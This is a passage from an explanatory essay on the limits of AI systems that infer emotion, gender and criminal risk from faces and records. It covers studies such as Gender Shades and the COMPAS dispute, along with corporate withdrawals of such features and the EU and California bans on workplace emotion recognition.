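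A large study that supports the idea of shared expressions illustrates the same difference. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed people 2,185 short videos of things such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Viewers recorded their faces with a webcam and reported their feelings by choosing from 34 emotions. This produced 45,231 recordings, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked for Hume AI, which develops emotion-recognition technology.

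In one study, English and Japanese speakers reported 21 distinct kinds of feeling in response to similar videos, and at least 12 of these could be predicted from facial expressions. This is good evidence that emotions have regularities across cultures, and that a list of six emotions leaves most of them out. Averaging the expressions of everyone who had watched a video gave predictions of how it made people feel on average, and these correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

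Predictions of the average feeling were much less accurate when based on a single viewer's recording, at 0.26 for an American and 0.14 for a Japanese viewer. The researchers compared each prediction with what other viewers had reported, so these figures do not measure how well the program recognised the feelings of the person in the recording. Two features of the study also limit what it can show about everyday life. The researchers told viewers to "use your face expressively", after some people in a pilot had said they were suppressing their reactions. The Japanese results also rest on only 61 people, who watched an average of 274 videos each.

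Averaging helps because people react differently and their differences cancel out. Cowen and colleagues estimated that one American's expression captured 14.5 percent of the variation in the average American expression that was relevant to the prediction. If r² is the share that one person captures, a group of N people captures

N r² / (N r² + 1 − r²).

With an r² of 0.145, averaging the faces of ten people captures 63 percent of the variance, and averaging thirty captures 84 percent. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal from the faces of a test audience. An employer could not learn as much by recording one worker thirty times, because that worker's own habits would appear in every recording and would not cancel out. The fourth of the five assumptions set out at the beginning, that what holds for a group also holds for an individual, fails here.

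### Repairs to the data

Developers have tried to answer these objections with better data, for example by including a wider range of faces and cultures. Cowen and colleagues found that a model trained on Americans and tested on Japanese viewers, or the reverse, predicted less well than one trained and tested in the same country. Much of the gap arose because many expressions were weaker in Japan. After they adjusted each country's scores for its usual intensity, the predictions improved greatly. This technical fix meets part of the objection about generality, but it does not help a worker who is less expressive than other people from the same country.

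Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, found a way to separate facial movements from appearance. They had 5,833 people in six countries imitate the expressions in 4,659 photographs and rate each expression on 48 emotions and mental states. Because many different people made the same expressions, a network could learn to ignore the shape and colour of a face. It identified 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. The method should reduce the risk that a program mistakes someone's natural features for a mood, and it replaces six crude categories with a richer description. But the network still predicts the meaning that people attribute to a movement.

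Another repair is to replace posed expressions with real ones. For *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (2025), Cong, Yurdum and colleagues filmed Dutch and Chinese volunteers recalling emotional events from their own lives, then posing the same eight emotions. Across three studies with 2,408 observers, people recognised the posed emotions much better. They were better at recognising negative emotions, such as anger and fear, than positive ones when the faces were posed, but worse when the expressions were spontaneous. A program that performs well on actors may therefore lose the most accuracy on anger and distress, the emotions an employer is most likely to want to detect. Cong and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatic classifiers also did worse on spontaneous expressions.

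Even trained actors do not keep to the theory's typical faces when given a detailed situation to perform. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of such performances covering 13 emotions. Of these, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

Training on spontaneous expressions, labelled by the people who had the feelings, would be an improvement because it targets what people actually feel. It would also make the programs look worse, because developers would have to report results closer to the modest correlations above instead of a high rate of agreement about posed photographs.

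Some developers have dropped the categories and score feelings on continuous scales, usually from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and from calm to excited (arousal). This allows for mild and mixed feelings, but it may not work any better across cultures. In the study by Cowen and colleagues, English and Japanese speakers' reports of specific emotions such as amusement and sadness correlated at over 0.9 across the videos, after an adjustment for chance variation. Valence correlated at 0.74 and arousal at about zero. These figures describe people's reports rather than their faces, but a program cannot learn a universal scale of arousal from reports that disagree about it. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), researchers also know less about how cultures differ in making expressions than in recognising them.

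### Context, voices and language models

Barrett and colleagues take adding context more seriously than any other repair. A scowl in a quarrel probably means something different from a scowl at a spreadsheet, so a program that can distinguish the two should raise fewer false alarms, which meets the objection about specificity. In the study of professional actors, observers also judged the photographs differently when they read the scenario behind each one.

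The more a program relies on information about the situation, the less its prediction depends on the person. If its data show that a customer has just insulted a worker, it can predict anger without analysing the worker's face. That prediction will be right about most people, but wrong about a worker who has stopped caring what customers say.

Some companies already combine facial analysis with voice and bodily signals. Affectiva, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spin-off, offers facial analysis that customers can combine with eye tracking, voice analysis, heart rate and brain activity. If the signals are partly independent, together they should predict emotion better than any one of them. But like facial expressions, the other signals can vary for reasons unrelated to feeling. Barrett and colleagues found that heart rate and skin conductance also vary with context, and a voice can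 sound cold whatever the speaker feels. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports the case of Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health-care company Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her difficulty with software that scores her empathy. More recordings of hoarse people might solve Pillion's problem, but the software might still misjudge workers who stammer or speak in a flat voice.

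Multimodal language models, which take in images, sound and text together, could combine all these repairs. They can follow what two people are saying, recognise where they are and draw on vast amounts of writing about how people react to events. They may well guess feelings as well as a thoughtful stranger, and they will do best when people say how they feel. But they have mostly learned how people usually react, which helps least with an unusual person. Their progress is also hard to measure, because the best available record of emotions is what people are willing to report. In the 2026 lie-detection contest described earlier, the winning entry used a language model to interpret facial movements, and judges could at least score it against a record of who had lied.

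Calibrating a program to each person is the repair that best meets the objection about individuals. Barrett and colleagues recommend that researchers study individuals in depth, in many situations and at different times of day, and record their posture, gait, tone of voice, eye movements and even brain activity. The studies that Witkower and colleagues wanted to include take a similar approach, following one person through several emotions. A program calibrated to a particular worker's angry expressions would not rely on the assumption that the worker looks like everyone else when angry. This repair does the most for accuracy, but it is also the most intrusive, because an employer would need to record the worker for weeks and keep asking how the worker felt.

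### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft once sold access to a program that sorted faces into eight states, including contempt and neutral. Barrett and colleagues quote the company's claim that these emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 Microsoft said it would stop offering this feature, along with labels for gender and some other attributes. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising from expressions to feelings across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had a year to stop using it.

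Microsoft kept the technology for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. This exception can be defended because a blind user who asks about a face wants to know what a sighted person would see, and a program trained on observers' labels can provide roughly that. The app would go wrong only if it presented the description as knowledge of what the other person felt.

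A company's withdrawal binds nobody else, and an employer who wanted the feature could buy it from another firm.

### The European ban

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, cites the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems. Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three shortcomings in almost the same words. The recital also describes the systems as intrusive and cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and students.

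The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Under these guidelines, a job applicant counts as being in the workplace. A program may record that someone is smiling, but it may not infer that the person is happy. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its workers' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' emotions. The ban also does not cover software that infers a worker's mood from the wording of emails, because the guidelines limit it to biometric data.

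The guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use the safety exception to look for nervous employees who might be stealing. The medical exception does not allow an employer to monitor staff for stress or burnout. The Act does not count fatigue or pain as emotions, so a haulage company may use a camera to check whether its drivers are falling asleep.

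The ban's largest gap is in policing. It covers only work and education, so police may use emotion recognition on suspects, and border guards may use it on travellers, as iBorderCtrl's developers intended. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, as it does recruitment software. Anyone who uses emotion recognition must generally tell the people exposed to it, except when the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime.

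Fines for breaking the ban became possible in August 2025, but European regulators had already acted against emotion recognition under data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software that searched recorded customer calls for signs of emotion. The authority objected that the bank had not properly informed its customers or weighed their interests, and did not need to decide whether the software worked.

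### California's AB 1883

California's legislature passed a similar ban, AB 1883, on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) lists it among four laws on AI in the workplace. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system. The law applies to public and private employers. It exempts certain aviation, space, defence and national security work, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or contract.

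Legislators narrowed the bill considerably. Earlier drafts, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would also have banned employers from drawing conclusions from how people walk, or inferring their religion, disability or veteran status. Those drafts would have let workers sue, but the bill's author removed that right in a Senate committee, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, though one clause still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty.

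The penalty is at most $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg warn that it could add up if officials count violations by employee, by use or by incident. A call centre with 200 workers could owe up to $100,000 if each worker counted as a violation, but no more than $500 if the whole system counted as one. Courts can also order an employer to stop and award punitive damages.

Two parts of the law will probably cause argument. The first is a safety clause, which permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" they do not serve the two forbidden purposes. Employers could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever the aim is safety. Barnes & Thornburg read it more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they avoid the forbidden purposes. The drafting history supports the narrow reading, because a later draft dropped wording from the bill's summary that would have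 exempted any tool used to ensure safety. The difference matters for products such as SmartCap, a headband that measures miners' brain waves and warns them when they are tired. On the narrow reading, California forbids it, even though fatigue is not an emotion.

The second is the difference between a feeling and an impression. The company that scores Pillion's empathy could argue that it measures how she sounds to patients and infers nothing about what she feels. If a court accepted this, a call centre could keep its software and rename the score. The European guidelines similarly distinguish a smile from happiness, and an employer could punish a worker for failing to smile without mentioning emotion.

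### Invalidity or intrusion

Whether the exemptions make sense depends on why lawmakers object to emotion recognition. If they object because it does not work, an exemption for medicine or safety looks odd. A program that cannot tell whether an office worker is distressed will not work better in a hospital, where a mistake may do more harm. An exemption would then be reasonable only for uses with separate evidence that they work. Drowsiness detection is a good candidate, since researchers can check its warnings against closed eyes and drifting steering. Business groups that opposed AB 1883 asked for exceptions for tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help, most of which are events that someone can verify.

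Exemptions are easier to justify if the objection is to intrusion, because people accept some intrusions for a large enough benefit. Most passengers would want to know that a pilot was falling asleep, even if detecting it intruded on the pilot's privacy. But a system that produces false readings brings no benefit, so an employer who relies on a safety exemption should still have to show that the system works.

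The two objections, invalidity and intrusion, also lead to different results when the technology improves. A company with a better program could fairly ask legislators to lift a ban based only on invalidity. But if the company had improved the program by recording each worker for weeks, a legislator worried about intrusion would have more reason to keep the ban. The Assembly committee called the practices both invasive and scientifically questionable, and described the tools' accuracy as an open question. The final law does not mention accuracy, and its ban on neural data applies however well the sensors perform. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, argued that how people feel on a given day is part of "what privacy is made of".

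An objection to emotion recognition based on unequal power explains why Europe protects workers from it but not customers, since a customer can usually hang up or go elsewhere while a worker risks losing a job. It cannot explain why the protection does not cover police use. A suspect in an interview room is less free to leave than an employee and has more to lose from a false reading, and being under suspicion does not make a person's emotions easier to recognise from their face.

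## Sorting people in images by gender and other labels

A computer can guess a stranger's gender from a photograph much more reliably than their mood or honesty. By 2017 several companies sold programs that guessed gender, and researchers had proposed using them to count the women entering a shop or to choose which advertisement a passer-by sees. The programs did well on average but much worse on some groups. Engineers soon reduced the errors that seemed to come from unrepresentative data, but they had no similar fix for errors about people whose gender does not show in their appearance.

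### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They had noticed that the standard collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people. In one collection, released by a US government agency, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, so a program could have misclassified all of them and still scored above 95 percent.

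They therefore assembled a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the three darkest types counted as darker. The gender labels came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photographs themselves. The test was easy because politicians face the camera in reasonable light for official portraits.

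The programs correctly classified 87.9 to 93.7 percent of the politicians. They misclassified at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men but 20.8 to 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, where random guessing would misclassify about 50 percent.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the difference by using the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people of many skin colours. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Microsoft's program made no mistakes about the men or lighter-skinned women in the South African portraits, but it misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the companies' training data.

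### The repeat audit

The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the press reported them, and all three released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of people each program misclassified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
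|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 |

This is about as clear a success as a technical fix can have. Microsoft almost eliminated the gap between the two groups, and no company narrowed its gap by making its program worse for anyone else. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Publicity probably helped, since Amazon and Kairos, which got no such publicity in 2018, still had error rates like those the other companies had a year earlier. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, however, so they may have improved too.

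Even judged by error rates, the repair had limits. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 17 percent, because IBM counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99 percent confident. Progress at guessing gender also did not carry over to recognising individuals. A later US government test of 189 face-recognition algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

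To make face data more representative, IBM built a more diverse collection from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr without knowing they would be used in face-recognition research. *Facing Identity* (Santo, 2024) describes how *Gender Shades* led computer scientists to call for more photographs of Black and Brown people, and how activists objected. Tawana Petty, who worked on data justice in Detroit, wanted police cameras to recognise fewer of the city's residents, since better recognition would expose them to more surveillance. She was objecting to the misuse of a working system, and that objection becomes stronger as the error rate falls.

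### People whom two labels leave out

Both audits scored the programs on whether they chose correctly between "male" and "female". Buolamwini and Gebru used those labels because the companies did, but called this view of gender reductionist. They added that none of the companies had explained whether its program was supposed to detect a person's sex or gender identity.

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition. Of these, 94.8 percent treated gender as having exactly two categories, and 72.4 percent treated it as unchangeable. When one team's program labelled a picture female, the team commented, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" and did not consider that the person might be a trans woman. Keyes also looked at 12 studies that had used such programs as a research tool, mostly to study social media, and none mentioned this limitation.

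*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examines what happens to the people left out. The researchers collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags people had used to describe their own gender, and ran them through programs from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

| Hashtag | Average percentage classified correctly |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3 |
| #man | 97.6 |
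| #transwoman | 87.3 |
| #transman | 70.5 |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0 |

The last row follows from the programs' design. A program that can answer only "male" or "female" cannot be right about someone who is neither, so Scheuerman and colleagues did not need to run it to know its score for this group.

The errors about trans men and trans women are partly an ordinary data problem. IBM's program classified 94.3 percent of the trans women correctly and Clarifai's only 77.4 percent, so there was room to improve. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies' training data contained few trans people. Adding more would probably reduce the errors for those who look like other men or women. It might also enable a program to identify trans people, which a hostile government could use against them.

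Even unlimited data would leave some errors. Suppose 1,000 people look alike to a program, and 990 are women, six are trans men early in their transition and four are non-binary. The program has to give them all the same answer, and "woman" produces the fewest mistakes. This is 99 percent accurate but misclassifies all ten people who aren't women. More photographs would only raise the program's confidence in that answer. Developers who judge the program by its overall accuracy have no reason to change anything.

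A third label would not help much, because a developer would have to decide what a non-binary person looks like. One of the Instagram users described themselves as agender and wore a T-shirt reading "not cis", meaning their gender was not the one assigned at birth. Three of the programs classified this person as male, and Amazon's as female.

The first of the five assumptions set out at the beginning holds here, since men and women exist, though the programs' list of genders is too short. The second holds for most people, because faces, hair and clothes are strong signals of gender. The programs fail on the fourth assumption, that a pattern true of most people settles the individual case. This makes sorting people by gender an awkward example of a task that no program could perform, although *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) discusses it under the heading "Impossible AI" along with emotion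 recognition and predictive policing. A program that correctly labels 98 percent of the people who tag themselves as men or women is plainly detecting something, but it is wrong to claim that it detects everyone's gender.

Keyes also argues that each person is the final authority on their own gender, so it is wrong for a system to assign gender without asking, even when it guesses correctly. Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version of such a system "a contradiction in terms" and advises designers not to build one.

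The strength of this objection depends on how the guess is used. Some of the papers Keyes read proposed using the programs to guard toilets and changing rooms by alerting staff when someone of the "wrong" gender came in. A trans woman flagged this way could have to prove her gender to a guard or a police officer. The objection is very strong there, and even a program with a tenth of the errors would put some people in that position. It is weaker when a researcher estimates what share of a crowd are women, since nobody in the crowd learns of the guess or suffers from it. But non-binary people would be missing from the estimate, so the researcher would learn nothing about them. Scheuerman and colleagues also point out that some trans people may find a correct label affirming.

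### Google and Microsoft withdraw their labels

Google had never sold a program that classified the gender of faces, but its Cloud Vision service, which lists what a picture contains, used to label people "man" or "woman". On 19 February 2020 it began to return "person" instead. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* give the reason that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cite the company's principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

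Google's reason is too strong if taken literally, since people and programs infer gender from appearance all the time and are usually right. It would be accurate to say that nobody can infer everyone's gender this way. Even so, Google did something unusual for a technology company when it gave up a feature because of the assumption behind it, without waiting for a better version. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes Scheuerman, who was "very excited" that Google was taking the politics of classification seriously and thought that it wanted to set itself apart from its competitors. The article also reports that the competitors' programs misidentified 38 percent of trans men, but that was the result for Amazon, the worst of the four, and the average was just under 30 percent.

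Microsoft dropped its gender labels in June 2022, along with emotion inference and labels for age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up, as it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Natasha Crampton, the company's head of responsible AI, said that AI systems need to be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve", according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’*. Sarah Bird, a product manager, gave a more specific reason in a statement reproduced in Arteching's *Microsoft phases out AI facial recognition tool that identifies emotion*. She said customers could misuse predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

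Bird's doubts about definitions and scientific evidence concerned only emotion, so for gender Microsoft relied mainly on the risk of misuse. A false premise could not have been its reason for the whole list, because a beard is visible and a program can check for one. Microsoft's program was also the one that engineers had repaired best. It misclassified only 1.5 percent of the darker-skinned women in 2018, yet four years later Microsoft concluded that it should not offer such labels to everyone. IBM had left the face-recognition market altogether in 2020.

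Amazon instead kept the labels and changed how it described them. In the documentation for its Rekognition service, it tells developers that a prediction of "male" or "female" describes how a face looks in a picture and does not indicate gender identity. It also advises against using the prediction for decisions that affect people's rights, privacy or access to services. This correction is honest because Amazon now claims to measure only what the software can measure, but it works only if developers read the documentation and follow it.

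The law has mostly left these choices to the companies. Campaigners asked the European Union to ban gender prediction, but Sharma notes that the AI Act's ban on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data covers sexual orientation but not gender identity.

### The people categories of ImageNet

Developers have also given pictures of people labels other than gender. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues first released in 2009, had 2,832 categories for people. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, collected matching pictures from the internet and paid online workers to check them. ImageNet became famous because neural networks trained on part of it recognised objects much more accurately than earlier systems.

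In September 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen criticized ImageNet's categories for people in an essay, *Excavating AI*. The categories included "bad person", "kleptomaniac" and "failure", as well as racist and sexist slurs, and each contained photographs of real people. A picture of a child in sunglasses appeared under "failure, loser". Paglen's studio also trained a program on these categories and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, which labeled photographs that visitors uploaded of themselves, sometimes with slurs.

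Crawford and Paglen argued that removing the worst labels would not be enough, because labeling people in images assumes a fixed link between how they look and what they are. They compared the practice to physiognomy. Nobody can see in a snapshot whether someone steals compulsively. An online worker who has to choose a label anyway can only go by a stereotype, and a program trained on those labels learns the stereotype.

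Li and others who had built ImageNet were already working on a repair, which Yang, Qinami and colleagues described in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020). Graduate students first flagged categories that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or that could be offensive when applied to a stranger, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. Removing these 1,593 categories left 1,239. The team then asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining word brings a picture to mind. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more, so fewer than 6 percent of the original 2,832 passed both tests.

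The second test is close to what Crawford and Paglen had asked for, but it measures how easily people can imagine something rather than whether a photograph can show it. Most people can easily picture a burglar, with a mask and a sack, although real burglars look like anyone else. A word can therefore score well because its stereotype is vivid. In the terms used here, ease of imagining is the label, and it is an imperfect measure of the construct, visibility.

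### Whether deletion counts as a repair

Deleting a category is formally a technical fix, since it changes the labels but not the purpose of the collection. Researchers went on using ImageNet to train programs to recognise objects. Most of them lost almost nothing, because they had only ever used a selection of 1,000 categories, three of which were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

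The reasons for deleting a category matter more than the form the deletion takes. Yang and colleagues rejected 1,081 inoffensive categories because people could not readily picture them. In doing so, they came close to conceding that the pictures never contained the information needed to apply those labels, and no engineer proposed keeping the categories by adding more or better photographs. The 1,593 offensive categories are a mixed group. Removing a slur is a moral decision, because using it is wrong whether or not it picks out a visible group. "Kleptomaniac" is offensive and also does not pick out a visible group.

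The same distinction applies to Google's change. Replacing "woman" with "person" was a small adjustment to the Cloud Vision service, which also labels things like dogs and bridges, but it ended the service's labelling of gender. Whether a deletion repairs a system or abandons it depends on how broadly one describes the system, and a company will naturally prefer the broader description, in which it has fixed something.

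Crawford and Paglen themselves pointed out that deleting the original collection also makes it harder for outsiders to trace where a program's errors came from. Copies of the collection survive, as do programs trained on it.

### When a coarse label is useful

Supporters of gender labels can reply that *Gender Shades* needed them to show that the programs misclassified a third of the darker-skinned female politicians. A company that deletes the labels may lose its means of noticing discrimination. Scheuerman and colleagues accept that gender can be relevant to reducing bias, and ask developers to consider which kinds of bias a two-label scheme would hide.

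The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify programs that guess the gender of strangers. An audit needs gender labels for the people in its test set, and auditors can get them by asking those people. Keyes recommends self-description to social media researchers for the same reason, and Scheuerman and colleagues recommend it for any dataset that really needs gender.

An auditor checking, for example, whether a search for "chief executive" returns mostly pictures of men can't ask the people pictured their gender. Guessing from appearance is acceptable here, and arguably better than self-description, because the stereotype depends on the gender viewers perceive. Similarly, after Yang and colleagues had cut the categories, they had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in the remaining pictures so that researchers could draw more balanced samples. Workers could answer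 "unsure" for gender. Such labels do little harm as long as they describe a collection and nobody uses them to treat an individual differently.

Many commercial uses don't need a gender label. Scheuerman and colleagues observe that a cosmetics advertiser would do better to detect make-up in images, which would include everyone who wears it and exclude women who don't.

### Image models in 2025 and 2026

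The image models of the past two years are mostly language models that also accept pictures, and they answer in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Such a model will usually mention "a woman in a red coat" when describing a holiday photograph, but it will generally decline to guess a stranger's religion or sexual orientation. Developers set these limits partly through training and partly through rules for customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for instance, forbid classifying individuals by their biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. The rule is presumably not aimed at descriptions like "a woman in a red coat", but they rest on the same kind of guess that Google stopped making in 2020.

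Users can correct a model in conversation, which they could not do with the older programs. If the user replies that the person in the red coat is their brother, or is non-binary, the model can use the right words from then on. This partly fits Keyes's view, because what people say about themselves can override what the camera shows. But it helps only when someone who knows the person is taking part. A developer can also tell a model to label thousands of photographs with one word each, "male" or "female", and many models will comply. This recreates the two-label classifier that Microsoft withdrew, and the people in the photographs have no chance to correct it.

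## Scoring defendants for future crime

After an arrest in the United States, a judge must decide, often quickly and with limited information, whether to release the defendant until trial, set bail or keep the defendant in jail. Many judges receive a score that estimates the defendant's risk of committing a crime if released. The premise that this risk can be estimated is sounder than the premise of face-reading, because some people do commit crimes after release and their records give some indication of who will. People disagree about what the developers measure, how well anyone can predict it, and what a court may do with the scores.

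### How developers build a risk score

The best-known score is COMPAS, which Northpointe (now equivant) sells to American courts. The construct is the danger a defendant would pose to the public. The label is a new misdemeanor or felony offence within two years of the assessment, according to Northpointe's guide, as quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Researchers who test the score usually count new arrests instead.

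The inputs come from records and interviews. In Broward County, Florida, most people who enter the jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), the risk score uses only six of the 137 inputs that critics often cite, and most of the others help to assess what support a person needs. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the company publishes little about the formula.

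The software then ranks each defendant from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The data do not determine where these thresholds should lie. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 20, 35 or 45 percent chance of reoffending should count as high risk. As with the polygraph, a lower threshold catches more offenders but also causes more false alarms, and someone has to decide how many to accept. The judge makes the final decision and may ignore the score.

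A rival, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is more open. It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history, and gives separate scores for failing to appear in court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Its developers seem to have estimated the weights with a standard statistical method and rounded them to whole numbers, so a clerk could add up the points by hand. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that this formula also reflects a jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour.

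Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools, including both of these, scored from 0.64 to 0.73 on the accuracy index described earlier for the polygraph. Guessing scores 0.5 on that index. The polygraph's median in the laboratory was 0.86, although detecting a mock theft that has already happened is easier than predicting a real one.

### Where arrests depart from crimes

Suppose 1,000 people return from jail to each side of a town, and 400 on each side commit a crime within two years. Police patrol the east side more heavily and arrest 300 of the offenders there, but only 200 on the west side. A program that predicted re-arrest perfectly would flag 300 people in the east and 200 in the west. It would make the east side look 50 percent more dangerous, but its test results would show no errors, and more arrest records would show the same gap.

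Nobody knows how large this distortion is, because no complete record of crimes exists. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) expect it to disadvantage Black people, whom American police arrest disproportionately. The label is also broad. If it includes any misdemeanor within two years, it gives shoplifting the same weight as assault, which a judge worried about public danger would not do.

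Developers could narrow the label to violent crime, which would bring it closer to what the score is meant to measure. Arrests are probably a better guide to serious violence, because victims and police are less likely to ignore it. But violent crimes are rarer and harder to predict. COMPAS has a separate score for them, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that only 20 percent of its predictions of violent reoffending were correct, compared with 61 percent for reoffending in general. Narrowing the label therefore improves it but makes many more of the predictions false alarms.

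### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published its analysis in May 2016 with an article, *Machine Bias*. The article compared a Black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with an older white man who had shoplifted tools and had earlier armed robbery convictions. COMPAS rated the teenager high risk and the man low risk. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

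To see whether this was typical, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth with later criminal records. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table shows the results for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
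|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Re-arrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those flagged, share re-arrested (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not re-arrested, share flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those re-arrested, share not flagged (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly, but they relied on different rows. ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the score was biased. A Black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe answered with the third row. Among defendants COMPAS flagged, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend, so a judge could read a score the same way whatever the defendant's race.

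Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had mistakenly applied the two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from about 45 to 36 percent, along with the predictive values. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates, which started the dispute, remains.

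### Why the error rates could not match

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that no score could meet both sides' demands. Her proof uses only counting.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of people whom the score flags wrongly. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

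FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 0.17. The score performs equally well in both groups by two reasonable measures, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with more reoffenders.

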